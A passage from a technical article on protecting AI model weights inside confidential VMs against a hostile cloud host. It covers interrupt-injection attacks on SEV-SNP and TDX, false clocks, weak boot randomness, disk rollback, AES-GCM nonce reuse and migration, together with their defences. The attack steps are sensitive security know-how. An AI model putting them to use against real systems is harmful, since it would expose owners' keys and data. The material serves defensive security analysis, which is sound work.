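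The evidence for TDX is narrower. The waiting loops held each victim program at the vulnerable point until the interrupt arrived, so the tests showed that the injection works but not that a host can time it against unmodified software. The researchers had limited access to a TDX machine and left the timing to future work. They later confirmed on a production processor that the host could inject vector 0x80.

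The signal attacks also needed more help, and they damage a program's results without revealing its secrets. In principle, vector 0x80 could leak data directly by making the kernel write private memory to a shared area, but only if the interrupted program had the right values in four registers at that moment. The researchers did not look for such a program because they expected the search to be very hard. For a model owner, login services are the practical danger. A guest that only serves a model can leave out OpenSSH and sudo, although other programs may contain similar checks.

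CVE-2024-25744 covers vector 0x80, and CVE-2024-25743 covers the other injected vectors. The researchers told Intel and AMD about vector 0x80 in September 2023 and published their findings in April 2024.

### WeSee

Vector 29 starts the guest's #VC handler, which normally passes the guest's requests to the host through unencrypted memory. The processor records the reason for a genuine #VC in a register. Schlüter and colleagues found that an SEV-SNP host could inject vector 29 at any time and choose the recorded reason. Linux's handler did not properly check that the guest had executed an instruction that needs the host's help.

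If the host falsely claims that the guest has made a hypercall, the guest's handler copies the register rax to the host, puts the host's reply in rax and moves on to the next instruction. These steps are correct after a real hypercall, but here they let the host read and change rax and make the guest skip an instruction. In one example, rax contains a secret key that a program is about to compare with a visitor's key. The host can copy the secret key or replace it with the visitor's key.

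The host can also inject #VC while the handler is still processing an earlier one. The researchers used this to change a pointer inside the handler, which then copied kernel memory of their choice to the host or wrote the host's data into that memory. Linux already refused device access to encrypted pages, partly because of Radev's attack, but the host could make the handler skip the instructions that enforced this rule. Each read or write took 34 injections, and the host managed about nine reads or writes per second.

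| Case | Injections | Reported time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server's TLS keys | 288 | 6.0 seconds | Host decrypts the recorded session |
| Firewall | 238 | 2.2 seconds to make kernel code writable, 0.4 to change it | Guest accepts traffic that its rules forbid |
| Root shell | 2,891 | 3.1 seconds to search the page tables, 8.1 to insert code | Host can run any command as root |

The times are averages of three runs on one model of AMD server processor. The TLS attack applies when the web server passes its session keys to the kernel, an option that improves performance. None of the three cases needs a password or a guest account, but the attacker must know the kernel build and see which pages the guest executes. The researchers report that their injections always worked on the kernel they tested. On another version, the attacker may have to find different target functions or interrupt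 the guest after every instruction.

If each read yields eight bytes, copying a 100-gigabyte file of weights at nine reads a second would take about 43 years. A 32-byte disk key needs only four reads, which take less than half a second once the host knows where the key is. The host already has the encrypted file, so it could use the key to decrypt the weights. The root shell would also give the host quick access to them.

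This vulnerability, CVE-2024-25742, affects Linux before version 6.9 on both SEV-SNP and SEV-ES, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-25742*. The fix makes the #VC handler compare the claimed reason with the instruction the guest was executing. This is easy for many instructions, but device access uses the ordinary data-moving instruction, so the handler must also check whether the address belongs to a device. After the patch, the researchers could still obtain eight bytes of guest data because the handler copied a register to the shared block before it finished checking. The guest might then shut itself down, but the host would already have the data.

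Other software has its own #VC handlers. The paravisor COCONUT-SVSM checked that an instruction could cause #VC, but not that the claimed reason matched the instruction, so the researchers were able to corrupt a program's registers by claiming one kind of event at an instruction that causes another. Google's Oak project had a weaker check and fixed it after they reported it. The handler in Enarx, a third open-source project, was not vulnerable. The researchers could not determine whether Windows was affected.

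### Why TDX was less exposed

TDX stops a host from injecting vectors 0 to 30, apart from non-maskable interrupts, so the host cannot inject the exceptions that Heckler turned into signals. The blocked range includes vector 20, which triggers #VE, Intel's counterpart to #VC. Linux's #VE handler did not check for a real cause either, but Schlüter and colleagues could not exploit it. The handler gets the details of the event from the TDX module, so a host would have no direct control over them even if it could start the handler.

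Vector 0x80 is outside the blocked range because x86 treats it as an ordinary interrupt number. Only Linux and some other software use it for system calls. Schlüter and colleagues recommended that Intel block it too, but noted that this would break some older software that deliberately delivers it from outside.

### How the defences work

A guest on TDX can find out where an interrupt came from, because every external interrupt passes through the virtual interrupt controller, which keeps a record that the host cannot erase. Before Linux treats vector 0x80 as a system call, it checks this record and rejects the interrupt if it came from outside. A test version of this check took 14 lines of code and added 460 processor cycles to each genuine system call.

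The same check is not enough on SEV-SNP, because the host can also inject events through the control structure and leave no trace in the interrupt controller. Checking whether the two bytes before the point of interruption are the system-call instruction is also unreliable, because x86 instructions vary in length and those bytes could be the end of a longer one. Linux developers instead turned off support for 32-bit programs by default in SEV guests, which removes the vulnerable handler. This doesn't stop the signal attacks, and customers who still run 32-bit programs have a reason to turn it back on.

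AMD's own defences change how events reach the guest. Melody Wang (2024), in *Secure Interrupt Delivery for SEV-SNP Guests*, compares three of them.

| Defence | Where the check takes place | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Origin check on TDX | Guest kernel | External vector 0x80 |
| No 32-bit support | No check, since the handler is gone | Vector 0x80 |
| Instruction check in the #VC handler | Guest kernel | Most false #VC exceptions |
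| Restricted injection | Guest code that reads a queue | Whatever that code rejects |
| Alternate injection | Paravisor | Whatever the paravisor rejects |
| Secure AVIC | Processor, using the guest's settings | Interrupt vectors that the guest has not allowed |

With restricted injection, the processor lets the host inject only vector 28 (#HV). The host puts the details of an event in a queue in shared memory and uses #HV to tell the guest to look there. Schlüter and colleagues object that this changes how events reach the guest but doesn't filter them. The guest software they examined would have taken 0x80 from the queue and handled it as before. Melody Wang's slides show a trusted filter at this point. The objection therefore applies to the software of the time, since a guest can ignore a number in the queue but not a direct injection.

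Linux developers resisted using restricted injection in the main guest kernel. A second #HV can arrive while the kernel is still dealing with the first and corrupt its stack. AMD therefore prefers to combine it with alternate injection for Linux guests:

1. The host sends an event, using restricted injection, to a paravisor such as COCONUT-SVSM.
2. The paravisor decides whether to accept the event.
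3. If it accepts, the paravisor writes the interrupt into the saved state of the guest's virtual processor.
4. The guest operating system resumes and handles an ordinary-looking interrupt.

Each interrupt requires switching between privilege levels, which takes time. Schlüter and colleagues cite an earlier research system that placed a trusted layer inside an SEV guest and reduced the throughput of three server programs by 57% to 85%. AMD's version of this layer may perform differently.

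Secure AVIC moves the check into the processor. The guest owns the memory page that represents its interrupt controller, and Upadhyay (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 00/19] AMD* explains that new fields in that page help the guest limit which vectors the host can inject. This should avoid most of the switches, but it needs newer hardware. In 2024, Melody Wang described Secure AVIC as a feature of a future processor, and the WeSee researchers could not yet tell whether it would stop their attack.

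Later work has found problems in the new defences too. AMD's *Debug Exception Delivery in Secure Nested Paging* reports that a host could suppress debug exceptions in guests with restricted injection. AMD rates this flaw, CVE-2023-20573, as low severity. Melody Wang's *Secure Interrupt Delivery* (2025) describes a prototype of alternate injection in which interrupts disappeared if the guest returned control to the host during delivery. The paravisor now has to resend them, which the hypervisor used to do. None of these defences forces a host to send an interrupt that the guest is waiting for.

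### Support in 2026

Linux has had the origin check for TDX and the first fixes for SEV-SNP since 2024, but customers often run older kernels that a distributor maintains. In October 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2024-25742* still listed fixes as in progress for some versions of its Enterprise Linux 8 and 9, and said some other products would not be fixed. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10. Distributors add fixes to old versions without changing the main version number, so a model owner should ask whether the exact kernel build contains the patches.

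AMD's stronger defences also need support from the host's hypervisor, which standard KVM did not yet provide in mid-2026. The patches for restricted injection reached their fourth version in April, and in June Melody Wang told the kernel mailing list that she was still revising them (*Re*, 2026). Alternate injection depends on those patches and on separate work that lets KVM manage several privilege levels in one guest. Wang did not post the guest-side patches for alternate injection until the end of July (*[PATCH 0/7] Alternate Injection*, 2026).

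Linux 6.18 added guest support for Secure AVIC (*History log of /linux/arch/x86/kernel/apic/x2apic_savic.c*), but KVM's host support was still a request for comments in July 2026. Rao (2026), in *Re*, told reviewers that a guest needed one more kernel change to boot on it. On a standard KVM host, the signal attacks against SEV-SNP guests therefore appear to have no complete fix, more than two years after publication.

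Cloud providers do not have to wait for standard KVM. Ahoi Attacks' *Breaking Confidential VMs with Malicious Interrupts*, the researchers' website, records three replies from April 2024:

- Microsoft said that Azure's confidential VMs were not vulnerable because they use restricted and alternate injection.
- AWS said that it was preparing a fixed kernel for customers who run Amazon Linux with SEV-SNP. It added that EC2 relies on its own Nitro system, not on SEV-SNP or TDX, to protect customers.
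- Google was investigating and had neither confirmed nor denied the problem.

In these replies, only Microsoft claims protection against the whole class. AWS's answer is of limited use to a customer who chose SEV-SNP to avoid trusting Amazon's hypervisor, because Nitro's protection depends on that hypervisor. Without newer statements from AWS and Google, their customers should not assume that either injection mode is on.

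### Checking the defences through attestation

The launch measurement of an SEV-SNP guest should reflect whether restricted injection is on, though the attestation report does not appear to have a separate field for the injection mode. Melody Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v4 7/7] KVM*, identifies the setting as one bit in the saved state of a virtual processor. AMD's firmware hashes that state at launch, so turning the bit off should change the measurement. The model owner has to calculate the expected value with the bit on. If the owner instead copies the value from a guest the provider has already started, the key server may approve a guest without the protection.

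A match would still not prove that the guest rejects dangerous vectors, because with restricted or alternate injection, rejecting them depends on the code that receives the events. The owner needs to know which build of the kernel or paravisor the measurement covers, and what that build does with vector 0x80. The host selects Secure AVIC at launch, but the guest has to enable it afterwards. Rao (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v3 06/27] KVM*, notes that KVM cannot detect whether the guest has done so. The launch measurement doesn't show this either, so the owner has to infer it from the measured kernel and its settings.

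On TDX, the processor and the TDX module block the low vectors, and the quote identifies the module and its version. The check on vector 0x80 is in the guest kernel, so the key server has to compare the run-time measurement registers with the values expected for a kernel that contains the check.

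## Time and randomness under host control

A guest kernel can reject an unexpected interrupt vector, but it can't reject a false date or a random number that the host already knows. The date and the number are both malicious input as Reshetova and Bilbao use the term, so the guest has to get time and randomness from sources that the host doesn't control.

### Elapsed time and the time-stamp counter

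Software uses elapsed time to measure durations and calendar time to decide, for example, whether a certificate has expired. The processor can protect elapsed time but does not keep calendar time.

Every x86 processor has a time-stamp counter (TSC), a 64-bit register that counts clock cycles. A kernel that knows the counter's frequency can convert the difference between two readings into seconds. At 2 GHz, for example, 6 billion ticks take three seconds.

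Hypervisors adjust the counter so that a guest sees a steady rate even if it moves to a different processor. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, gives AMD's calculation for an ordinary guest, which simplifies to:

`guest counter = ratio × physical counter + offset`

The host sets both the ratio and the offset. It can stop the guest's counter by setting the ratio to zero, or turn it back by reducing the offset. Encrypting the guest's memory does not prevent this.

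Secure TSC, an optional feature of SEV-SNP, keeps the formula but takes the two values out of the host's hands:

1. The host tells the secure processor which frequency it wants the guest's counter to have.
2. The host supplies the initial state of each virtual processor, with a bit that turns Secure TSC on.
3. The secure processor sets the scale and offset for the first virtual processor, in encrypted memory.
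4. The guest asks the secure processor for the same values over their encrypted channel and copies them into the state of its other virtual processors before starting them.

The host therefore chooses the rate at launch but, as Dadhania explains in the patch *x86/sev*, cannot change it afterwards. The guest can read the frequency from a protected register. In a later *x86/sev* patch, Dadhania reports that this figure typically differed from the real frequency by about 0.2%, or almost three minutes a day, and proposes a correction. An error of this size matters more for scheduling than for checking certificates.

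Linux guests have supported Secure TSC since version 6.14, but the host has to enable it. Chaturvedi and Dadhania's *Enable Secure TSC for SEV-SNP* describes a QEMU option for doing so. KVM support was still under review in August 2025, according to the discussion in Dadhania's *KVM* (2025). A model owner therefore cannot assume that every SEV-SNP guest has a protected counter.

The TDX module always virtualises the timestamp counter (TSC). The patch discussion *x86/tdx*, on marking the TSC as reliable, lists the module's guarantees: all of a guest's virtual processors read consistent values, the counter never runs backwards on any of them, and the guest's configuration determines the frequency. The guest can get that frequency through a CPUID query that the module itself answers.

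### How kvm-clock brings the host back in

A guest with a protected counter can still end up with a false clock if its kernel chooses to use another one. KVM offers guests a paravirtual clock, which means one that guest and host software operate together. The host writes a starting time, a matching counter value and a conversion factor into shared memory. The guest calculates:

`time = starting time + (current counter − starting counter) × conversion factor`

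Suppose the guest's counter correctly advances by 2 billion ticks in one second. If the host has doubled the conversion factor, the guest will calculate that two seconds have passed, even though its counter reading and arithmetic are both correct.

Linux ranks its clock sources and normally prefers kvm-clock to the TSC, so Kleen and Reshetova disabled kvm-clock in Intel's modified kernel. Linux can also run a watchdog that compares the TSC with another clock and switches away from it if the two disagree. A host could cause a disagreement by leaving some virtual processors waiting. The kernel might then count timer interrupts instead, and the host controls how often those arrive. To prevent this, Intel's kernel turns off the watchdog and one of the possible replacement clocks.

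This work was still unfinished in the mainline Linux kernel in August 2026. Christopherson and Woodhouse's *x86* (2026), a series of 51 patches then in its sixth version, is mainly meant to fix cases where SEV-SNP and TDX guests use the host's clock instead of the protected counter. In May, Woodhouse noticed that a guest still used kvm-clock for part of its boot. Christopherson had seen this too, but wanted to leave it for later because the changes were already hard enough.

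The danger of a false clock depends on what the kernel uses it for. Linux has a separate scheduler clock, which helps it divide processor time among programs. Christopherson (2026), in *x86/paravirt*, proposes ignoring the host's version of this clock in confidential guests that have a trusted counter. He describes the possible attack on scheduling as "hand-wavy theory" and gives speed as the more important reason for the change. A false scheduler clock is unlikely to expose model weights, but a false clock used to measure time limits could let an expired permission keep working.

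### Pauses

Neither Secure TSC nor TDX forces the host to run the guest. A host can stop every virtual processor for an hour and then resume them. The physical counter keeps running during the pause, so the guest can detect from a protected counter that an hour has passed, but only when it next reads that counter.

The host can pause a guest after it checks the time but before it acts. Suppose the owner's key server permits the guest to serve a model until noon. The guest reads the correct time, 11:59, and starts answering another request. The host pauses it before it sends the answer and resumes it at 3 p.m., so the answer goes out three hours late even though the guest's clock was never wrong. Checking again just before sending leaves less room for such a pause but can't rule it out, since the host can pause the guest after any check. If a deadline has to hold, a machine outside the host's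 control must enforce it. For example, a server that receives the guest's messages can refuse any that arrive after noon.

The host also delivers timer interrupts, so a guest that sets a five-second timer may wake up after five minutes. A protected counter lets the guest measure the delay but not prevent it.

### A certificate that expired on 1 November

An ordinary virtual machine usually gets its initial date from an emulated clock chip or from kvm-clock. The host controls both. Intel's device restrictions leave the clock chip's ports open, so a TDX guest can still read a false date from the host.

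Suppose the model owner's guest downloads settings for the inference server over TLS from one of the owner's servers. In September, an intruder stole the private key for that server's certificate. The owner replaced the key and certificate, and the old certificate expired on 1 November. It is now 15 November, and the host's operator has obtained the stolen key.

1. The host starts the guest and sets the emulated clock chip to 1 October.
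2. The guest tries to contact the owner's server. The host redirects the connection to its own machine, which presents the old certificate.
3. The guest verifies the signature on the certificate, which is genuine. It compares the expiry date with its clock and concludes that the certificate has a month left.
4. The host's machine proves that it has the matching private key, and the guest accepts its settings.

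If those settings can make the inference server write the weights to an unencrypted disk, the host can copy them. The attack needs the stolen key as well as the false date, because an expired certificate alone does not let anyone impersonate the server. Online checks for revoked certificates may not help, because the host can replay an old statement that the certificate is good, and the false date makes it look current.

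Secure TSC would not have prevented any of this, because it would have counted forward accurately from 1 October. The guest can limit the damage by refusing any date earlier than the build date in its measured image. If the owner built the image on 10 October, the guest would reject 1 October, but the host could still choose 20 October.

### Authenticated network time

Kleen and Reshetova write that a guest can turn the TSC into "truly secure wall time" with an authenticated time server. The accuracy of that time depends on how long the server's reply takes to arrive, and the host can delay the reply because it carries every packet.

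The guest can bound the error as follows. It generates a random number, sends it to the server and notes its counter. The server signs the number together with the current time *T*. When the answer arrives, the guest checks the signature and the number, so it knows that the server wrote the answer after the request. If the counter shows that *d* seconds have elapsed, the true time is somewhere between *T* and *T + d*. The guest sets its clock to

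`T + d/2`

and can be wrong by at most *d*/2. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, the error is no more than 20 milliseconds. If the host holds the answer for ten minutes, the bound grows to five minutes. The guest can refuse answers that take longer than, say, one second. A host that delays every answer can then keep the guest from learning the date, but not give it a wrong one.

This reasoning holds only if the counter is trustworthy. Without Secure TSC, the host could let the guest send its request on 1 October, stop the guest and its counter, and deliver the answer on 15 November. The guest would measure a delay of a few milliseconds and accept a signed date that was six weeks old.

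The guest must also authenticate the time server before it has a trustworthy date. Network Time Security, the standard protection for the internet's time protocol, begins with a TLS connection, and TLS checks the dates on certificates. A host with an old stolen key for the time server could therefore repeat the attack from the November example. To avoid this, the owner can put the time server's public key in the measured image and have the guest accept only that key, whatever the date. Checking the time with several independent servers also helps, since the host would need keys from more than one of them.

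The owner's key server already exchanges messages with the guest at startup, so it could also supply the time. The server would have to sign the time. Encrypting it with the guest's public key would not be enough, because the host can see that key and use it to encrypt a false time.

### Why a new guest has little randomness

Linux mixes values that an attacker should not be able to predict into an entropy pool. Entropy here means how much of the input an attacker doesn't know, in bits. Linux uses the pool to derive a secret key for ChaCha20, a cipher that expands the key into as many random-looking bytes as programs request. If an attacker knows all of the input, they can predict the output, however random it looks.

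A physical computer gathers entropy from small irregularities in its hardware and from its users' actions. A newly started confidential VM has no keyboard and no earlier activity to draw on, and most of its other entropy sources go through the host.

| Source | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Timing of interrupts | Choose or observe when they arrive |
| Virtio random-number device | Supply bytes that it already knows |
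| Time-stamp counter | Set it, or estimate it closely if Secure TSC protects it |
| Seed file on disk | Replay an old copy, and read it if the disk is unencrypted |
| Seed from the boot loader | Supply it, if the boot loader gets it from the host |
| RDRAND and RDSEED instructions | Hide them from the guest or perhaps exhaust them |

RDRAND and RDSEED return random bits from a generator on the processor. The host does not supply these bits, so the two instructions are a confidential guest's only source of randomness that doesn't require trusting the host. Radev's 2020 study showed that a host can make a guest's early random values predictable by first hiding RDRAND.

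The other sources do no harm if the pool also contains enough secret bits. Donenfeld (2024), in *x86/coco*, notes that adding data of any quality, even garbage, can never make Linux's generator worse. But it is a problem if the kernel counts the host's contribution as secret. Kleen and Reshetova warn that Linux's estimate of how much entropy it has collected can be wrong in a TDX guest, because the estimate is based partly on interrupts, which the host controls. Intel's kernel therefore always counts the processor's instructions as a trusted source.

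### Guessing a key with 20 unknown bits

Suppose a guest starts without RDRAND, and the host knows everything that went into the entropy pool except for 20 bits. The guest generates the key pair to which the owner's key server will encrypt the weights key. It asks for a 256-bit private key and gets one of the usual length, but the key can have only

`2^20 = 1,048,576`

different values, one for each possible state of the pool.

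The host sees the guest's public key on its way to the key server. It runs the same key-generation code on each of the roughly one million possible inputs until one produces that public key, along with the matching private key. At 10,000 attempts a second, this takes at most 105 seconds, and on average about half that. When the key server's reply passes through, the host decrypts it with the private key, obtains the weights key and decrypts the weights file, which it already stores.

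The attestation report in this attack is genuine, and its launch measurement matches. The hash of the public key in the report is also correct, because the guest generated that key. With 256 unknown bits, the same search would take around 10^60 years, even at a billion attempts a second.

### The RDRAND requirement

Since April 2024, Linux has panicked (halted with an error) when booting as a confidential guest on x86 if it cannot get 256 bits from RDRAND because the instruction fails or is missing. Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken* reports that the change went into Linux 6.9-rc3. A host that hides RDRAND, as Radev's did, now stops the guest instead of weakening its keys.

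Donenfeld, who wrote the patch, argues that an ordinary machine with a broken RDRAND can still gather entropy from other sources, but that the failure is "catastrophic" for a confidential guest because the guest has no other source. He is mainly concerned with the first seeding. Once the generator has 256 secret bits, he considers the consequences of a later failure much more theoretical.

Developers disagreed about what an RDRAND failure means and how the kernel should respond. RDRAND can report that it has no value ready, and software normally tries again. Kleen and Reshetova thought that a host could cause failures by draining the generator, which all software on the processor shares, and that programs might then fall back on sources the host controls. Their kernel retries forever. Donenfeld, in *CoCo/RDRAND brokenness fixes*, instead treated a failure as a sign of a broken processor.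 That version would also have stopped retrying and printed a warning on every kind of Linux machine. His third version, from 21 February 2024, had only one patch, for confidential guests.

Halting at boot is the right response whether the processor is broken or the host is draining the random number generator. The guest should not generate keys on a broken processor, and if the host is responsible, the guest loses only availability by halting. A panic is also easier for an operator to notice than an endless loop. The case for halting is weaker after boot, because an ordinary program inside the guest might then be able to crash the guest by exhausting the generator.

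Donenfeld put the rule in the code for confidential guests on x86 rather than in the core of Linux's random number generator. Other platforms therefore aren't subject to a requirement that makes sense only when the host is hostile.

The patch also has a CVE number, CVE-2024-35875. Szubowicz's *x86/coco* requested that the patch be included in CentOS Stream 9, which uses an older kernel. As with the interrupt fixes, a model owner has to check the exact kernel build.

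The requirement catches an instruction that reports failure, but it doesn't check the quality of the bits when the instruction reports success. In October 2025, AMD disclosed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED on its Zen 5 processors could return zero too often while signalling success (CVE-2025-62626). The 64-bit form was unaffected, and because the fault was in RDSEED, it did not defeat the RDRAND check. A program that called the faulty forms directly could still have generated weak keys. A similar fault in RDRAND could leave a confidential guest that relies on it alone with no other source of randomness to compensate. However, customers already trust the same processor to encrypt the guest's memory, so the requirement does not add a new party to the trusted computing base.

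### What attestation records and what a guest can check

A launch measurement has no entry for the clock source or the seeding policy. The verifier has to infer both from the software and settings that the measurement covers.

| Property | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Protected counter | Bit in the measured processor state | Always on; quote identifies the module |
| Counter's frequency | Not in the measurement | No field in the quote |
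| Kernel's choice of clock | Follows from kernel and command line | Follows from kernel and command line |
| RDRAND requirement | Follows from kernel build | Follows from kernel build |
| Correct date | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Entropy the guest collected | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The kernel's command line can override the choice of clock, so a verifier can infer the kernel's behaviour only if the launch measurement or TDX's run-time registers cover both the kernel and its command line. Kleen and Reshetova write that TDX measures the structure in which the host sets the counter's frequency, but MRTD covers the guest's initial pages and the quote doesn't list the frequency, so the owner probably cannot check it remotely. The guest can still read the frequency from the TDX module, so an unusual value should not by itself give the guest a false clock.

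The model owner can have the guest run its own checks before it requests the weights key. On SEV-SNP, a processor register shows whether Secure TSC is on. Linux reports its current clock source, and the guest can stop if it is kvm-clock. Even if the guest passes this check, the kernel may have used kvm-clock earlier in the boot or may still use it for scheduling. Intel's modified kernel sets a warning flag when someone has used the command line to switch off its protections, and a program in the guest can read that flag.

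The guest needs secret random bits before it creates its key pair, and a signed date before it uses a certificate's expiry date to decide whether to accept it. These steps run inside the guest, so the key server can rely on them only if it has verified the software that performs them.

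## Restart, rollback and migration

A guest with the right date and good random numbers still can't detect whether its disk is current or an older copy. The host controls the disk, when the guest starts, how many copies of it run and on which machines.

### Five things a host can do with a guest

| Host action | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the guest | Permitted | Permitted |
| Give it an old disk | Left to the guest | Left to the guest |
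| Run two copies of its image at once | Permitted | Permitted |
| Suspend and resume it | Permitted, but the host cannot swap in older memory | Permitted, but the host cannot swap in older memory |
| Move it to another machine | Only if the guest's policy allows a migration agent | Only if the guest's attributes allow migration |

A restart wipes the guest's memory, so any record of its earlier runs must come from its disk or from another machine.

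Suspending a guest is less dangerous because the hardware keeps protecting its private memory during the pause, so only the time has changed when it resumes. Saving a guest to a file and resuming it later is different because the private memory has to leave the machine in encrypted form. TDX handles this as a "cold" migration, using the same mechanism that moves a running guest.

The host cannot simply duplicate a running guest's memory, but it can start the same image again. Both copies then have the same launch measurement, as does every later restart. The measurement is a hash of only the guest's initial state, with no serial number, launch time or disk contents. It could not include anything unique to one launch, because the owner has to calculate the expected value in advance. The two copies' attestation reports differ in the value the guest supplies, since each copy generates its own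 key pair.

A host's operator can split a guest's history in two by restoring an old disk or running a second copy. *The Forking Way* (2024) calls this forking and describes it for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Suppose the model owner's guest allows each customer 1,000 queries a day, to make it harder to imitate the model by collecting its answers. A customer working with the operator uses up the quota. The operator then restores the disk to its state from that morning, and the customer gets another 1,000 queries. The operator could also run two copies from the start, each of which would allow the customer 1,000 queries.

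### Why encryption and integrity checks do not provide freshness

Encryption hides the disk's contents, and an integrity check shows that someone with the right key wrote them. If the host restores yesterday's disk, it still decrypts and passes the check, because the guest wrote it. The values the guest checks against are on the same disk, so the host restores them along with the data.

A running guest can detect a rollback by keeping a hash of the disk's current state in private memory. The host can get around this by crashing the guest before rolling back the disk. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rollbaccine*, call this an offline rollback attack and point out that the restarted application cannot distinguish it from an ordinary crash. Their example is a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and writes its count to disk after every attempt. A host that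 keeps restoring an earlier state of the disk gives an attacker unlimited guesses.

Data that never changes is easier to protect. The owner can put a hash of the weights file into the measured image, and the guest can then reject any other version. However, the host can still start last month's image with last month's weights, since both are genuine and they match each other. If the owner replaced those weights because they contained a backdoor, the key server has to stop accepting the old image's launch measurement, or the host can bring the backdoor back.

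### A nonce that repeats

Rollback can also break encryption that was sound before. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, takes a key and a nonce, a number that the guest must never use twice with the same key. It derives a keystream *S* from them and combines it with the plaintext by bitwise exclusive or (⊕). It also produces a tag that reveals changes to the ciphertext.

Suppose the guest numbers its nonces and stores the latest number on disk.

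1. Yesterday evening the number was 1,000, and the host copied the disk.
2. Today the guest encrypts a log entry *P1* with nonce 1,001. The host keeps the ciphertext *C1*.
3. The host stops the guest, restores yesterday's disk and starts the guest again.
4. The launch measurement matches, so the key server releases the same disk key. The guest reads the number 1,000 from the disk.
5. The guest encrypts a new log entry *P2* with nonce 1,001, which gives the ciphertext *C2*.

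Both entries now have the same keystream, and it cancels out:

`C1 ⊕ C2 = (P1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ S) = P1 ⊕ P2`

If the host's operator knows the first entry, perhaps because it records a prompt that the operator sent as a customer, the operator can use a second exclusive or to recover the other entry, up to the length of the shorter one. The host could also calculate private weights from public ones if a guest saved a public base model and then, after a rollback, saved a private fine-tuned version with the same nonce.

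The repeated nonce also lets the attacker forge data. AES-GCM calculates each tag from the ciphertext and a secret hash key, then hides the result with a mask that depends on the nonce. Two tags with the same nonce share a mask, so combining them cancels it and leaves an equation for the hash key. An attacker who solves it can alter any ciphertext under that encryption key and supply a valid tag. The attacker does not learn the encryption key, so entries whose nonces never repeated stay hidden at first.

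Forgery can expose those secrets too. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* describes an enclave that stores an encrypted signing key outside its protected memory. The attacker flips one bit of the encrypted key, has the enclave sign something with the altered key, and tests the signature against two possible public keys. The key that verifies the signature shows whether the original bit was 0 or 1. Repeating this for every bit recovers the whole signing key. The enclave in this example uses random nonces, but these also start to collide if a program uses too many. The usual limit is 2^32 encryptions per key, and an enclave without reliable storage can't keep count of them.

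A guest that numbers its nonces can avoid reusing one with the same key after a rollback by generating a new random data key at every start. Nonce 1,001 is then safe to use again, because the guest has never used it with the new key. However, the host can still supply yesterday's data.

### What the remedies cost and whom they trust

A guest can detect an old disk only if it has a record of the latest state and the host cannot roll that record back. The quorum figures in this table come from Chu and colleagues, and the rest come from *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which presents a storage system for confidential VMs.

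| Remedy | Cost | Whom the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter in SGX | 60 to 250 milliseconds per update; wears out within days | Maker of the extra hardware |
| Remote state service | 1 to 76 milliseconds per update | Whoever runs the service |
| Quorum of guests | At least one more machine; up to 19% slower in most tests | The hardware protection on the other machines, and a service that tracks membership |
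| Key release once per boot | About 188 milliseconds per start | The key server |

A monotonic counter is a number that can only go up. The guest stores the counter's current value with its data, then compares the stored value with the counter at startup to detect rollback. Confidential VMs have no such counter of their own, so designers have used one from SGX. A virtual TPM inside a paravisor doesn't solve the rollback problem by itself, because it usually keeps its own state between restarts on a disk that the host controls.

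Even a perfect counter may not stop a second copy from running. *No Forking Way* (2023) explains that if two copies start between two updates, both find the current value and continue. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) reports that some services that replace the counter have the same weakness during setup, and that preventing it may require another trusted party.

With a remote state service, the guest reports each new counter value to a machine that the host does not control. CVM-Store reduces the overhead by grouping writes into epochs and reporting once per epoch. If the guest crashes, the host can return it to the last reported epoch but no further. Depending on the settings, this loses up to one or two epochs of work. Longer epochs cut the overhead for files and logs from 8–10% to about 2.5%. In Sommer and colleagues' own tests on SEV-SNP, large files came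 within 1% of the SSD's raw write speed and within 1% to 19% of its read speed. Performance was worse with small files, and a simulated mail server ran at 0.29 times the speed of an ordinary Linux file system. Applications also have to use CVM-Store's own interface.

Rollbaccine works with unmodified applications. It sits below the file system and copies every write to other confidential VMs. After a crash, the guest fetches the latest state from them and repairs its disk. Rollbaccine waits for the other machines only when an application requests confirmation that data is safely stored, so its overhead depends on how often that happens. A mail-server test that makes these requests constantly lost 71% of its throughput.

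A quorum can protect against rollback even if one provider runs all the machines. If the provider restarts them all at once, it destroys the guests' record of the latest state. The guest then finds too few machines to confirm that its disk is current and refuses to continue, so the attack causes an outage.

The model owner's key server can detect old attestation reports and unexpected restarts with little extra overhead. It sends each new guest a fresh random number, which the guest includes in its attestation report together with the hash of its public key. The server can then check that the report is not an old one, a check that AWS Nitro Enclaves also need. The server also receives a key request at every start, because a guest cannot decrypt anything without the key. An owner who expects one restart a month and sees fifty in an hour can stop releasing keys.

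The key server cannot verify that the previous copy of a guest has stopped. Chu and colleagues describe a host that fakes a crash, waits for the user to approve a replacement, and then sends clients to whichever copy it chooses. Their solution gives every restarted guest a new identity and excludes the old one. This works for machines that check identities, but the old copy still has its keys and can still answer anyone who doesn't check.

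A hash in the measured image and a key release at every boot are probably enough for a guest that only serves fixed weights. A guest that keeps quotas, logs or its own fine-tuned weights also needs a remote service or a quorum.

### How a confidential VM moves

Providers move virtual machines between servers to repair hardware or install updates. The host must not see a confidential VM's memory during the move, so both vendors have a second confidential VM decide where the guest may go.

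In SEV-SNP, a migration agent decides which destinations are acceptable for a guest, so a dishonest agent could send the guest to a machine that an attacker controls. The guest's policy determines whether it may have an agent, and the host attaches the agent during launch. The guest's attestation report identifies the agent but does not describe its software, so the key server has to match the identifier with a report from the agent itself.

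Intel calls its counterpart the migration trust domain. Swidowski and colleagues describe a live migration, during which the guest keeps running for most of the time:

1. The host attaches a migration trust domain to the guest before it finishes the launch, so the guest's report can include a hash of it. A second one runs on the destination machine.
2. The two verify each other's attestation evidence and compare it with a migration policy, which sets requirements such as minimum version numbers.
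3. They exchange encryption keys that the TDX modules generated.
4. The source module encrypts the guest's memory and settings. The host carries the encrypted pieces to the destination, where the other module checks and decrypts them.
5. The source guest stops for a short time while the last changes cross, and the copy on the destination starts. Only one of the two may run at any moment.

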